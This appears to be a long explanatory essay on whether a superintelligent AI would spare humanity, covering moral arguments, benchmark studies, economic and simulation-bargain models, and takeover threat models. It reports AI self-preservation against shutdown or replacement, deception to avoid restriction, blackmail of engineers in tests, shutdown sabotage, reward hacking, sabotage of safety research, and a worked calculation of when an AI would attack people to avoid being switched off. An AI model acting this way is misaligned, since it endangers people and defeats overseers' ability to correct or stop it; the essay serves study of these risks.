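Some people hope a superintelligence would come to care about others simply because it was so intelligent. In the blog summary *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, perhaps because their intelligence helped them see that it was evil. This is weak evidence, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice, and the Nobel-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were committed Nazis.

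The full paper, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), answers two more careful arguments. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice other important things may depend on each other. If so, an AI could hardly become very intelligent without becoming good at moral reasoning. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon added that people can reconsider their goals, so a superintelligence should be able to as well.

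Dung accepts that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone else, but denies that this would make it want to act on its answers. An AI that wanted only paperclips would expect fewer paperclips if it changed its goal, so it would have no reason to change it, just as someone who wants a football team to win has no reason to start supporting its opponents. People sometimes revise their deepest goals, but Dung replies that they do not revise basic drives such as the need for food, and that an AI may differ from people in this respect.

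The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström considered an argument which assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right feels some motivation to do it. The last assumption is called moral internalism. If all three are true, a superintelligence would apparently have to be moved by morality. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality, about 65% favoured objective moral truths and 41% favoured internalism.

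Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. It allows that a machine could state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and would mean only that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

Other writers reach similar conclusions. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered whether intelligence could make an AI kind because kindness was useful to it, because it kept a kind disposition, or because it came to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient or unlikely unless people designed the AI to be kind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would arrive at the same moral insights.

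These replies show that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but not how often the two go together in practice. Dung's positive evidence is that engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward, including pointless ones such as collecting game points by moving in circles. He admits that it might be harder to train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with an arbitrary reward. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which other desires can override moral motivation. A motive that weak would not stop an AI from doing something that greatly advanced its other goals, but it might be enough if sparing people took almost no resources.

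### What current models give up for others

Experiments on current models can at least show whether training has produced any care so far. Some use hypothetical choices. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model gave away 46.4% of its money on average in a sharing game. This is weak evidence of care, because a language model has little use for money. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), exchange rates calculated from GPT-4o's choices between outcomes implied that it valued its own well-being above that of an average middle-class American.

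Stated preferences like these may have little effect on behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models by having them write essays, translations and other texts for a competition. If a model won, a sponsor would pay for some outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred texts written for an outcome the model had ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting texts 76.8% of the time. The consequences did have some effect, because the models wrote worse texts when the sponsor would pay for something plainly harmful.

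Other tests make the model give something up. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts models in the position of a manager who can meet a target only by harming people. In a comparison set, only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture are at risk. GPT-4o spared people in 44% of cases but sacrificed the objects in 97%, so it treated the two differently. Claude Sonnet 4 spared people in 96% of cases but sacrificed the objects in only 13%, so much of its restraint may have been a general tendency to avoid damage of any kind. All the models were more careful when the harm affected more people, and several were less careful when the gain was larger. An agent that gave human welfare a positive but limited weight would behave in the same way.

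In some tests, helping people means the agent must give up its own existence. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated emergencies, including one in which an industrial control system must destroy itself to prevent an explosion while workers are inside. Models protected the people in 59% to 86% of such episodes. When nobody was in immediate danger and models could avoid restriction or replacement by deceiving people, they reached the outcome that favoured people in only 10% to 58% of episodes. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested 15 more recent models on decisions about their own shutdown, replacement or retraining. They put their own continuation ahead of what the user needed in 26.4% of episodes. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the highest was 64%, for Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a large difference between two models from one company suggests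 that this behaviour depends heavily on how developers build and train a model.

Models may also care about the wrong beings. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for signs that models consider the welfare of other AIs. Claude Opus 4.8 was more willing to help another AI when it had to give up less to do so, and both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured models from their own family. The study measured behaviour and could not establish the motive. But if an AI did set aside a few resources for weaker agents, it might use them to help other AIs rather than humans or other living things.

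Animals are a useful test because they are weak and rarely appear in a model's instructions. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for customers who did not mention animal welfare. Picking at random would have avoided bullfights, elephant rides and similar activities 65% of the time. The best model avoided them 64.7% of the time and the worst about 19%. When the travel company described itself as caring about animals, avoidance rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The harmful outing was always the closest match to the customer's request, so the low avoidance rates partly reflect the models' efforts to please the customer.

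*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of the willingness-to-pay test, in a farming game where nine models drove tractors to collect corn. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it with no penalty or go round it, which usually used 2 units of fuel out of a full tank of 208. The tractors had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without killing anything. When the instructions said that the models' morality also counted towards the score, the share of encounters in which they killed the animal ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. Most models crushed hay bales far more often than animals, so they were not just avoiding obstacles.

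Without the line about morality, all eight models with usable results killed animals in more than 84% of encounters. Even with that line, adding four short points about how to drive the tractor raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 also killed animals more often when sparing them used more fuel, from 17% at 1 unit to 38.7% at 8. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were partly protecting the farmer's property. No real animal was at risk, and the models' responses sometimes described the task as a game. The results show how easily instructions can change a model's apparent care, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat real animals.

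Two units of fuel is about 1% of a tank, so most of these encounters could not show whether a model cared as slightly as Christiano had in mind. But in about 22% of cases the detour used no extra fuel, so an agent that gave the animals any positive weight, even a trillionth, should have gone round them every time. Some models still drove over them, and their messages suggested carelessness more than cruelty. Greenblatt allows for the same failure in a superintelligence, which might care very slightly about people and never get round to saving them.

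## Reasons for an indifferent machine to leave people alive

An AI that gave people no weight at all might still keep them alive because they were useful to it. Let b be what the AI would lose if people died, such as their work, the knowledge it could gain by studying them, or a payment from someone else who wanted them alive. An indifferent AI would then take the Earth's resources only if

g > c + b

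where g is again what the resources are worth to the AI and c is what it would cost to collect them. If b is large enough, people survive even though their welfare appears nowhere in the formula. But b can shrink. An AI that keeps people for their work has no reason to go on keeping them once something else does the work better.

### Trading with ants

People who hope that a superintelligence would trade with humans often hear the reply that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, asked why humans don't.

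Grace pointed out that people could take almost nothing useful from ants by force, because what ants have to offer is mainly work. This challenges the usual explanation for why people don't trade with ants, which is that the strong can take whatever the weak have. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue into cracks. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at roughly 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so Grace guessed that a colony might work for $5, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

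These are rough guesses, but ants could charge several times as much and still be cheap to hire. Grace thinks people don't hire them because nobody can explain the offer to an ant, and an ant may be unable to keep a promise for even five minutes. An AI could explain to people what it wanted, so even people with no useful skills could agree to get out of its way, just as ants could save themselves by leaving a kitchen if anyone could tell them to.

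That last offer is useful only if there is somewhere else to go, and an AI that wanted all the sunlight would leave nowhere. Ants also have work to sell largely because they fit where people can't, but engineers can build machines of almost any size. Grace accepts that people will at some point be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people. But she sees no reason for this to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful in some niches for a while.

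People could also offer peace. If the AI would lose something by fighting them, both sides would do better to settle, and the AI should be willing to give up anything worth less to it than what it would lose. For a machine far stronger than its opponents, that might be very little. Even rational agents can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that conflict always looks wasteful afterwards, but the strategy that led to it may have been the best one given what each side knew. For example, a house seller who turns down low offers will sometimes lose a sale that would have suited both seller and buyer.

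### Comparative advantage

An old result in economics seems to guarantee that people will always have something to sell. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to a robot and a person. Suppose each can spend a day on either of two jobs:

| Worker | Circuit boards made in a day | Solar panels cleaned in a day |
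|---|---|---|
| Robot | 60 | 30 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up two circuit boards for every panel it cleans, and the person gives up only a fifth of one. Suppose the person cleans five panels and the AI that owns the robot pays one board for each. The person ends the day with five boards instead of one. The robot saves a sixth of a day, in which it makes ten more boards, so the AI is five boards better off after paying the person.

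Dividing the work still produces a gain if the robot becomes a thousand times better at both jobs. But the example only shows how one robot and one person should divide the work, assuming that the person is already there and that keeping them alive takes no resources.

A day of the person's cleaning is worth at most ten boards to the AI. If food, water and shelter cost twelve, the AI will not pay a wage that the person can live on. If the land and energy that support one person could run a second robot instead, the AI would gain 50 boards a day by switching. The person is worth keeping only if they use less than a sixth of what a robot uses. Cars replaced most working horses in this way, because the horses' work became worth less than the hay they ate.

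People may be more useful than robots to an indifferent machine at first, because there are eight billion people and few capable robots. But the electricity needed to grow one person's food under lamps could run several of today's AI chips around the clock.

### Theft, taxes and credit

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that even a greedy and indifferent AI would usually leave people something. In his example, the AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson works through four situations.

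In the mildest scenario, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. If people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, the AI expects punishment, so it buys zinc instead of stealing it.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but that equally strong AIs control other regions, and people can move their work there. If the local AI takes everything, people leave and its income falls for good. It could instead skim off a share small enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, T its yearly income from skimming, and s its yearly income after people have moved. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the value it places on a unit of zinc next year compared with one now. The AI skims if

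δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, it skims as long as δ is at least 0.5, meaning that next year's zinc is worth at least half as much to it as this year's.

The same inequality applies if one AI rules everybody and nobody can leave. Its income still falls after a theft, because people who have just lost everything have little reason to produce more than they need. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why some autocrats tax their subjects instead of plundering them. A secure ruler gains when the subjects prosper. Thompson allows that the AI might still enslave people, but argues that a patient owner would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if that made them produce more.

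Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one opportunity to take anything. People respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves hardly anything to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. It will do this if

β ≥ I/E

where E is what the trade is worth to it, I is what it gets by ignoring people and doing something else, and β is how much it values zinc delivered later. If the AI is less patient than this, it ignores people and they live at subsistence level. Thompson based this model on Peter Leeson's research into how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits. The game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI never gets a chance to take its payment back. A real thief would have one.

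Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future. He expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient, and warns that designing AI to be short-sighted to make it safer could backfire.

The last three models depend on the AI doing worse if people produce less. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, suggesting that a superintelligence would have better uses for its mind than mining zinc, such as interstellar engineering. But it could build simple machines to do the mining, so it would not have to spend much thought on zinc.

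Suppose the AI in the earlier example can also replace people. It takes everything, goes ten years with no income while it builds automatic mines, and then collects 200 units of zinc a year from the same land. The table shows what all the zinc it will ever get is worth to the AI, with later years counting for less.

| Value of next year's zinc compared with this year's | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
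|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 109 | 86 | 100 |
| 70% | 147 | 200 | 113 |
| 95% | 480 | 1,200 | 2,375 |

An impatient AI plunders people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them. Patience protects people in Thompson's models, but it endangers them once machines can make better use of the land. The AI could also keep taxing people while it built the mines, which would make replacing them even more attractive.

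Replacing human workers with machines also weakens the other protections. A rival AI would not welcome refugees whose work was worth less than the space they took up, and an AI with its own mines would have no reason to pay people in advance for zinc. A threat to punish the AI by cutting off its electricity works however unproductive people are, but only while they still control the electricity.

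Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, but it is unclear what they could offer if it wanted nothing they had.

His models are more convincing for the first years after a takeover. Until machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories, an AI would need many people alive and working. That need might not last long. If automated industry began at 1% of the size of the human economy and doubled every year, it would be the larger of the two in seven years.

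### Whether a curious AI would keep people

An indifferent AI might also keep people alive to study them. Elon Musk made this idea part of his plans for the AI company xAI in July 2023. He said he wanted its AI to be as curious and truthful as possible because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

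Musk defended the idea again in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and would lose the information humanity contains and the chance to see how people develop. He added that this was a matter of probabilities and that an AI might not stick to its mission.

One good argument is that life on Earth is an irreplaceable source of knowledge. It took about four billion years to reach its present state, and nobody can repeat the process exactly. An AI that wanted knowledge, and did not yet know which facts would matter to it later, would be taking a foolish risk if it destroyed that life for a billionth more sunlight.

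But Musk was comparing people with rocks. Patel objected that the AI would compare people with whatever it could turn them into, which might be more interesting. Musk replied that an AI should want variety as well as numbers, and Patel pointed out that it could build a million different kinds of robot. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Musk did not seem very concerned whether humans survived, as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

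Even an AI that found people fascinating would not need eight billion of them. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to measure how common a trait is to within about one percentage point. A million people would narrow that to a tenth of a point, and the rest would add almost nothing. By the same reasoning, the AI might value an unknown species of beetle more than another million humans.

An AI that kept people alive out of curiosity would not have to treat them well. Victorian naturalists who loved butterflies killed them and pinned them to boards. No ethics committee would allow some of the most informative experiments on people, such as raising children without language to see what they invent. Curiosity alone gives an AI no reason to avoid them. It might keep a small, varied population under observation, or scan people's brains and reuse the land.

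### Payment from outside

An indifferent AI might spare people because someone else might want them alive and offer something in return. If it spread through space, for example, it might meet aliens who felt some sympathy for other living things and would trade resources for the humans it had spared.

In a comment on David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Soares wrote that aliens might well buy copies of people's brain states. But an AI would need far fewer resources to store brain scans than to maintain a living population, so this trade would give it a reason to scan everyone before killing them. The buyers would then decide what happened to the copies.

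An AI might even spare people in return for something that happens in a place it can never reach. In acausal trade, two agents that cannot communicate or affect each other each work out what the other would do and act accordingly. Suppose people keep control of AI in some worlds and lose it in others, where these worlds might be distant regions of a huge universe or parallel branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The civilisations that kept control could set aside some planets for making paperclips, on condition that paperclip-making AIs elsewhere spare their own makers. An AI that valued paperclips wherever they existed, and correctly predicted this offer, would get more of them by leaving people alone.

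How much a successful civilisation must offer depends on how often people succeed. If they succeed in 1% of worlds, there are 99 failures for every success, so each successful civilisation would need to give up more than 99 planets to secure one planet in each failed world. With about 4 × 10²⁰ stars in reach, it could easily spare them.

### The AI that might be in a simulation

Matolcsi thinks the same bargain is easier to understand in terms of simulations. He proposes that if people build a superintelligence that does what they want, their descendants should simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over.

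If a simulated AI takes over, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It must also change its own code to make this binding before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that meets these terms receives ten planets in the real universe, while one that doesn't gets at most a computer to run on.

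An AI in the real world could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability it assigns to being in one. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it isn't, so it should spare them if

10p > 1 − p

That is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The simulators could raise the reward if AIs tended to think the probability was lower, or if sparing people meant giving up more. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce the resources within an AI's reach by at most a hundred-millionth, and he thinks enough people would be willing to give several times that amount.

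The number of planets offered to the AI can also depend on how it treats people. Matolcsi would offer ten if it left people alone, minus some for each person killed during the takeover, but only two if it killed their bodies and ran copies of their minds. He would add up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants did not object to. Despite the title of his post, he says the plan involves no trick, because people who succeed really would give up planets to rescue people who fail.

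Versions of the idea go back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson proposed one on an online message board. Turchin (2021) addressed *Message to Any Future AI* directly to an unfriendly AI, telling it that there were "several instrumental reasons" not to exterminate humanity. Matolcsi also hopes that a future AI will find his post and take it as evidence that civilisations like ours make such offers.

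### Soares's reply

Matolcsi was replying to an earlier essay in which Soares argued that decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose, would not by itself get people "nice things". A paperclip maximiser that reasoned perfectly would cooperate only if it expected to get more paperclips by doing so. Soares agreed that an AI might be in a simulation, but saw no particular reason to think its simulators would reward it for being kind to people rather than for something else. Matolcsi answered that the descendants of a successful humanity are among the most likely to simulate the moment when people build AI, and that they would have an obvious reason to reward kindness.

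In the comments, Soares focused on whether the successful worlds would have enough to trade. A person may put the chance of success at 50% only because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If it is very hard, people might fail in nearly every branch of history that starts from the present. Soares imagined that success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, which gives a chance of 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². The survivors in those rare branches could not buy a single star for everyone else even if they gave up everything they had.

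Matolcsi replied that the worlds offering planets need not have split from ours so recently. Fifty years ago, small random events could still have changed which people were born. Soares agreed that luck has far more influence over that length of time, but thought that more distantly related worlds would have far more failed worlds to rescue. Ryan Greenblatt and Matolcsi also argued that anyone who thinks a few more years of safety research could make a difference can hardly believe that success depends on 75 coin tosses. This is a strong reply to the most extreme figures. It does not establish that the chance of success is as high as 1%, but the trade would still be feasible at one in a billion, when each successful world would have to give up about a billion planets.

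Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, noted that a victorious AI could run simulations too. If people win in only 1% of worlds, an AI that wins the rest need only run as many simulations per world as they do for a young AI that finds itself in a simulation to be 99% sure that people aren't running it. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. In a simulation that offers no reward, an AI neither gains nor loses real planets by sparing people, so its decision still depends on the simulations that do offer one. To change that decision, the victorious AI would have to offer more than humanity does, and an AI that values all planets equally would not give up more than one planet to save one.

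The researcher Wei Dai doubted that the successful civilisations would hand over the promised resources, because people alive today cannot bind their descendants, or even their future selves, who will already be safe. Wei Dai compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep such a promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Not everyone would have to take part, since a small group could provide the resources.

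Soares and Matolcsi then started to work out the terms of a bet, and in doing so Soares conceded that an AI should be willing to take the simulators' offer if the simulations were convincing enough, subject to some conditions about what different AIs value. He still expected that if anyone compensated the AI, it would more likely be kind aliens than surviving humans.

An AI might also ignore such reasoning. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen. Many shrewd people would also refuse. Or the AI might want something so terrible that no decent civilisation would offer it as a reward.

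Even an AI that accepted the whole argument could kill a great many people while taking power. Matolcsi expects it to avoid pointless deaths, since each one lowers its reward. But if it were racing against other AIs, and nuclear or biological weapons improved its chance of winning, it might use them, because it would be weighing a reward of a few planets against most of the reachable universe.

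## Deliberate harm: removing a threat, and hostility for its own sake

An AI that released a disease to defeat its rivals would intend people to die, but it might have nothing against them. It would be like the dam builder who poisons ants to protect the embankment, not the hostile builder who pays to destroy the harmless colony on the dry hillside.

An AI could easily come to treat people as a threat to be removed, because they can switch it off or build another AI to compete with it. It would harm them out of hostility only if it came to want harm for its own sake.

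### Attacking before people can interfere

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes) that a powerful AI with almost any ambitious goal would be more likely to achieve it if nobody could switch the AI off or change it. The AI could ensure this by killing people or "containing" them so that they could not interfere.

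A simple calculation shows when an attack would pay. Suppose that people will switch the AI off with probability p if it does nothing, and that an attack on them would succeed with probability q. If the attack fails, they certainly switch it off. Let V be what the AI expects to achieve if it keeps running, and suppose it achieves nothing once it is off. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)V and attacking is worth qV, so the AI attacks if

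p + q > 1

V cancels out, so the threshold for attacking is the same for an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to compute digits of pi. If the AI estimates a 30% risk of shutdown, it attacks only when its chance of winning is above 70%, but at a 90% risk, any chance above 10% is enough.

Fear on both sides can make an attack more likely. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because the other might be about to. In the same way, people who think an AI has a reason to attack will be quicker to switch it off, which raises p and strengthens the AI's reason to attack.

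The calculation depends on how much the AI would lose if people shut it down. An AI that cares only about today's task loses nothing if people switch it off tomorrow, and one whose successor will pursue the same goal loses very little. But a victory might bring the AI far more than V, because it could then use the Earth's resources as it liked. Karnofsky finds this part of his argument less convincing than the rest.

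People might no longer be able to shut down an AI that had copied itself to thousands of data centres. They could still build a rival, which was Soares's other reason for expecting an attack. But the AI could prevent that by seizing the factories that make advanced chips. Without those factories, people would be no more able to build a superintelligence than they were in 1950. Killing everyone would help only if the AI could not guard the factories or keep people from building new ones.

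### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

A far stronger AI would find it easier to guard the factories, so it would have less to gain from killing. Suppose a fairly weak AI has a 40% chance of taking over without mass killing and a 60% chance with it, while for a much stronger AI the chances are 99.9% and 99.99%. Killing improves the weak AI's chances by 20 percentage points, but the strong AI's by only 0.09 points.

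Even that small improvement, worth nearly a thousandth of everything the strong AI hopes to gain, could outweigh a slight concern for people. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive might leave them the Earth after it had won, but it would kill them to gain almost a million times that much. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt likewise thinks that a tiny motive to spare people could protect them from the growth of machine industry but probably not from the takeover itself. Protecting them from the takeover would require a motive that ranked among the AI's main concerns.

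Greenblatt guesses that if industrial growth does not wipe people out, the takeover would kill about 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. It might kill most people or almost nobody. Failed attempts could also kill many people. If there were many rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to gain from a pandemic. An AI that had won only partial control might kill most of the survivors to keep it, or spare people because it still needed human allies.

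A weak AI also has less reason to attack. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies consider making their AIs prefer a modest, reliable gain to a gamble on a huge one. Roughly, such an AI would prefer to cooperate if it thought its chance of being paid for cooperating was higher than its chance of succeeding in a rebellion. This would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. The greatest danger of killing during a takeover may therefore come from AIs that are strong enough to think an attack worthwhile but too weak to win without many deaths.

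### Blackmail in a test

Some AI models have already tried to harm people who were about to switch them off, though only in fictional tests. Nolan reported in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail engineers it expected to shut it down, threatening to expose their secrets. This looks like a small case of pre-emption, in which the harm served only to keep the model running.

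Researchers at Anthropic later gave a different explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026). They concluded that the company's safety training had covered too few situations in which a model acts on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI character to behave. It had probably learned those expectations from science fiction.

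Two of their findings support this. In a test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Training on stories alone also reduced harmful behaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

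Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this kind of test, according to The Next Web (2026). A score of zero does not prove that the problem is gone. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations much like the test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did.

Experiments on shutdown have a similar difficulty. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow shutdown. Other researchers then found that much of this behaviour came from unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task. That incentive is still a reason to worry, since it is also why Russell's robot would resist being switched off before it had fetched the coffee.

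### Where a wish to harm could come from

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as wanting, for its own sake and at least in some conditions, to frustrate what others want. This is close to placing a negative weight on others' welfare. The definition includes wanting to harm everyone, to take revenge or to harm one particular group. They describe four ways training might produce spite.

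Competition is the most direct way that training could make an agent hostile. If trainers keep only the agent with the highest score in a group, an agent can succeed by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. In a contest between two players that depends only on the gap between their scores, lowering the opponent's score by a point helps as much as raising one's own by a point. In the formula U = G + wH, with H as the opponent's score, such a contest rewards an agent for having w = −1. Trainers could reduce this pressure by judging each agent on its own score.

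A reputation for spite can also be useful, because others may give in to an agent that will accept large losses to punish them. If an agent learns to threaten savage punishments and its opponents always give in, it never has to carry out a threat, so nothing in training corrects it for being too savage.

An AI might also copy spite from people, who often retaliate when they gain nothing by it. Macé and colleagues note that few people want to harm others in general, but that people everywhere want to punish wrongdoers, and that hatred of outsiders has played a large part in genocides. Finally, a mild hostile tendency in an AI might grow out of proportion. Human revenge probably evolved because it deterred attacks, yet people take revenge in ways that deter nobody, and some belief systems have included eternal torment for sinners.

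An AI could also acquire goals about people because people are so prominent in its training, and these goals need not involve hatred. An AI that wanted approval, for example, might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. It would not be indifferent to people, but it would not be trying to make them worse off. Greenblatt's estimates count such rewiring as death.

Greenblatt thinks goals like this are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now. Greenblatt guesses that an active wish to kill people, or to do something equally bad to them, adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

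Bargaining could lead even an indifferent AI to hurt people. If kind aliens would pay an AI to spare humans, the AI might also threaten to torture humans unless the aliens paid a ransom. It would want the ransom, not the suffering, so it would still be indifferent by the willingness-to-pay test. But if it carried out the threat, the victims could suffer something worse than death. The AI would have much less reason to threaten a civilisation that was known never to pay ransoms.

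Lastly, a person could order an AI to do harm. The person would then be the hostile one, and the AI might only be obedient. Past atrocities needed many soldiers, clerks and drivers, some of whom refused to take part or warned the victims. Machines that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle. Greenblatt's figures exclude this danger because they cover only takeovers by AIs that no group of people controls.

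### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task could make it broadly malicious. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the study, which *Nature* published in January 2026. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

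*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training answers were secure, or when they were insecure but had an educational purpose. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce it. The model apparently learned something from seeing a programmer give flawed code to a user who had not asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

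To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which match recognisable ideas. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training and picked out 1,000 of about 2.1 million features. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see which changed the model's behaviour.

The feature with the strongest effect was one the researchers called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the badly trained models removed most of their malice. Several other important features were related to sarcasm.

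Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it is first trained on. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a villain in other ways too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these characters, using four smaller models that anyone can download. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on subtly harmful advice. Strengthening random features had almost no effect. The researchers then searched a million web pages for the text that most activated the harmful features, and found many passages about villains, domination and abuse.

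Training the models on those human-written passages did not reliably make them malicious, while training them on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same material led to malicious answers, though only up to about 10% of the time. This may be because the question-and-answer training attaches an existing character to the role of assistant. The web pages are also only a substitute for the models' real training text, which the companies have not published.

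These answers look more like hostility than most of the damage agents do by accident. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to tell a stranger to rob a bank. But Wang and colleagues removed almost all of the malice from a malicious GPT-4o by training it on only 120 examples of secure code, and a deep hatred of people would be unlikely to disappear after so little training in programming.

### Models that learn to cheat

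Betley's team chose bad examples on purpose. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied one way something similar could happen during ordinary training. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models in the study that had learned to cheat on programming exercises also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals.

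MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. As with the educational code, a questionable act led to general malice only when training provided no innocent explanation for it.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. They then looked for misbehaviour in other situations. In one, the model was a trading assistant whose role would expand if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could frame someone. On an overall measure of misalignment, five models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had been told cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

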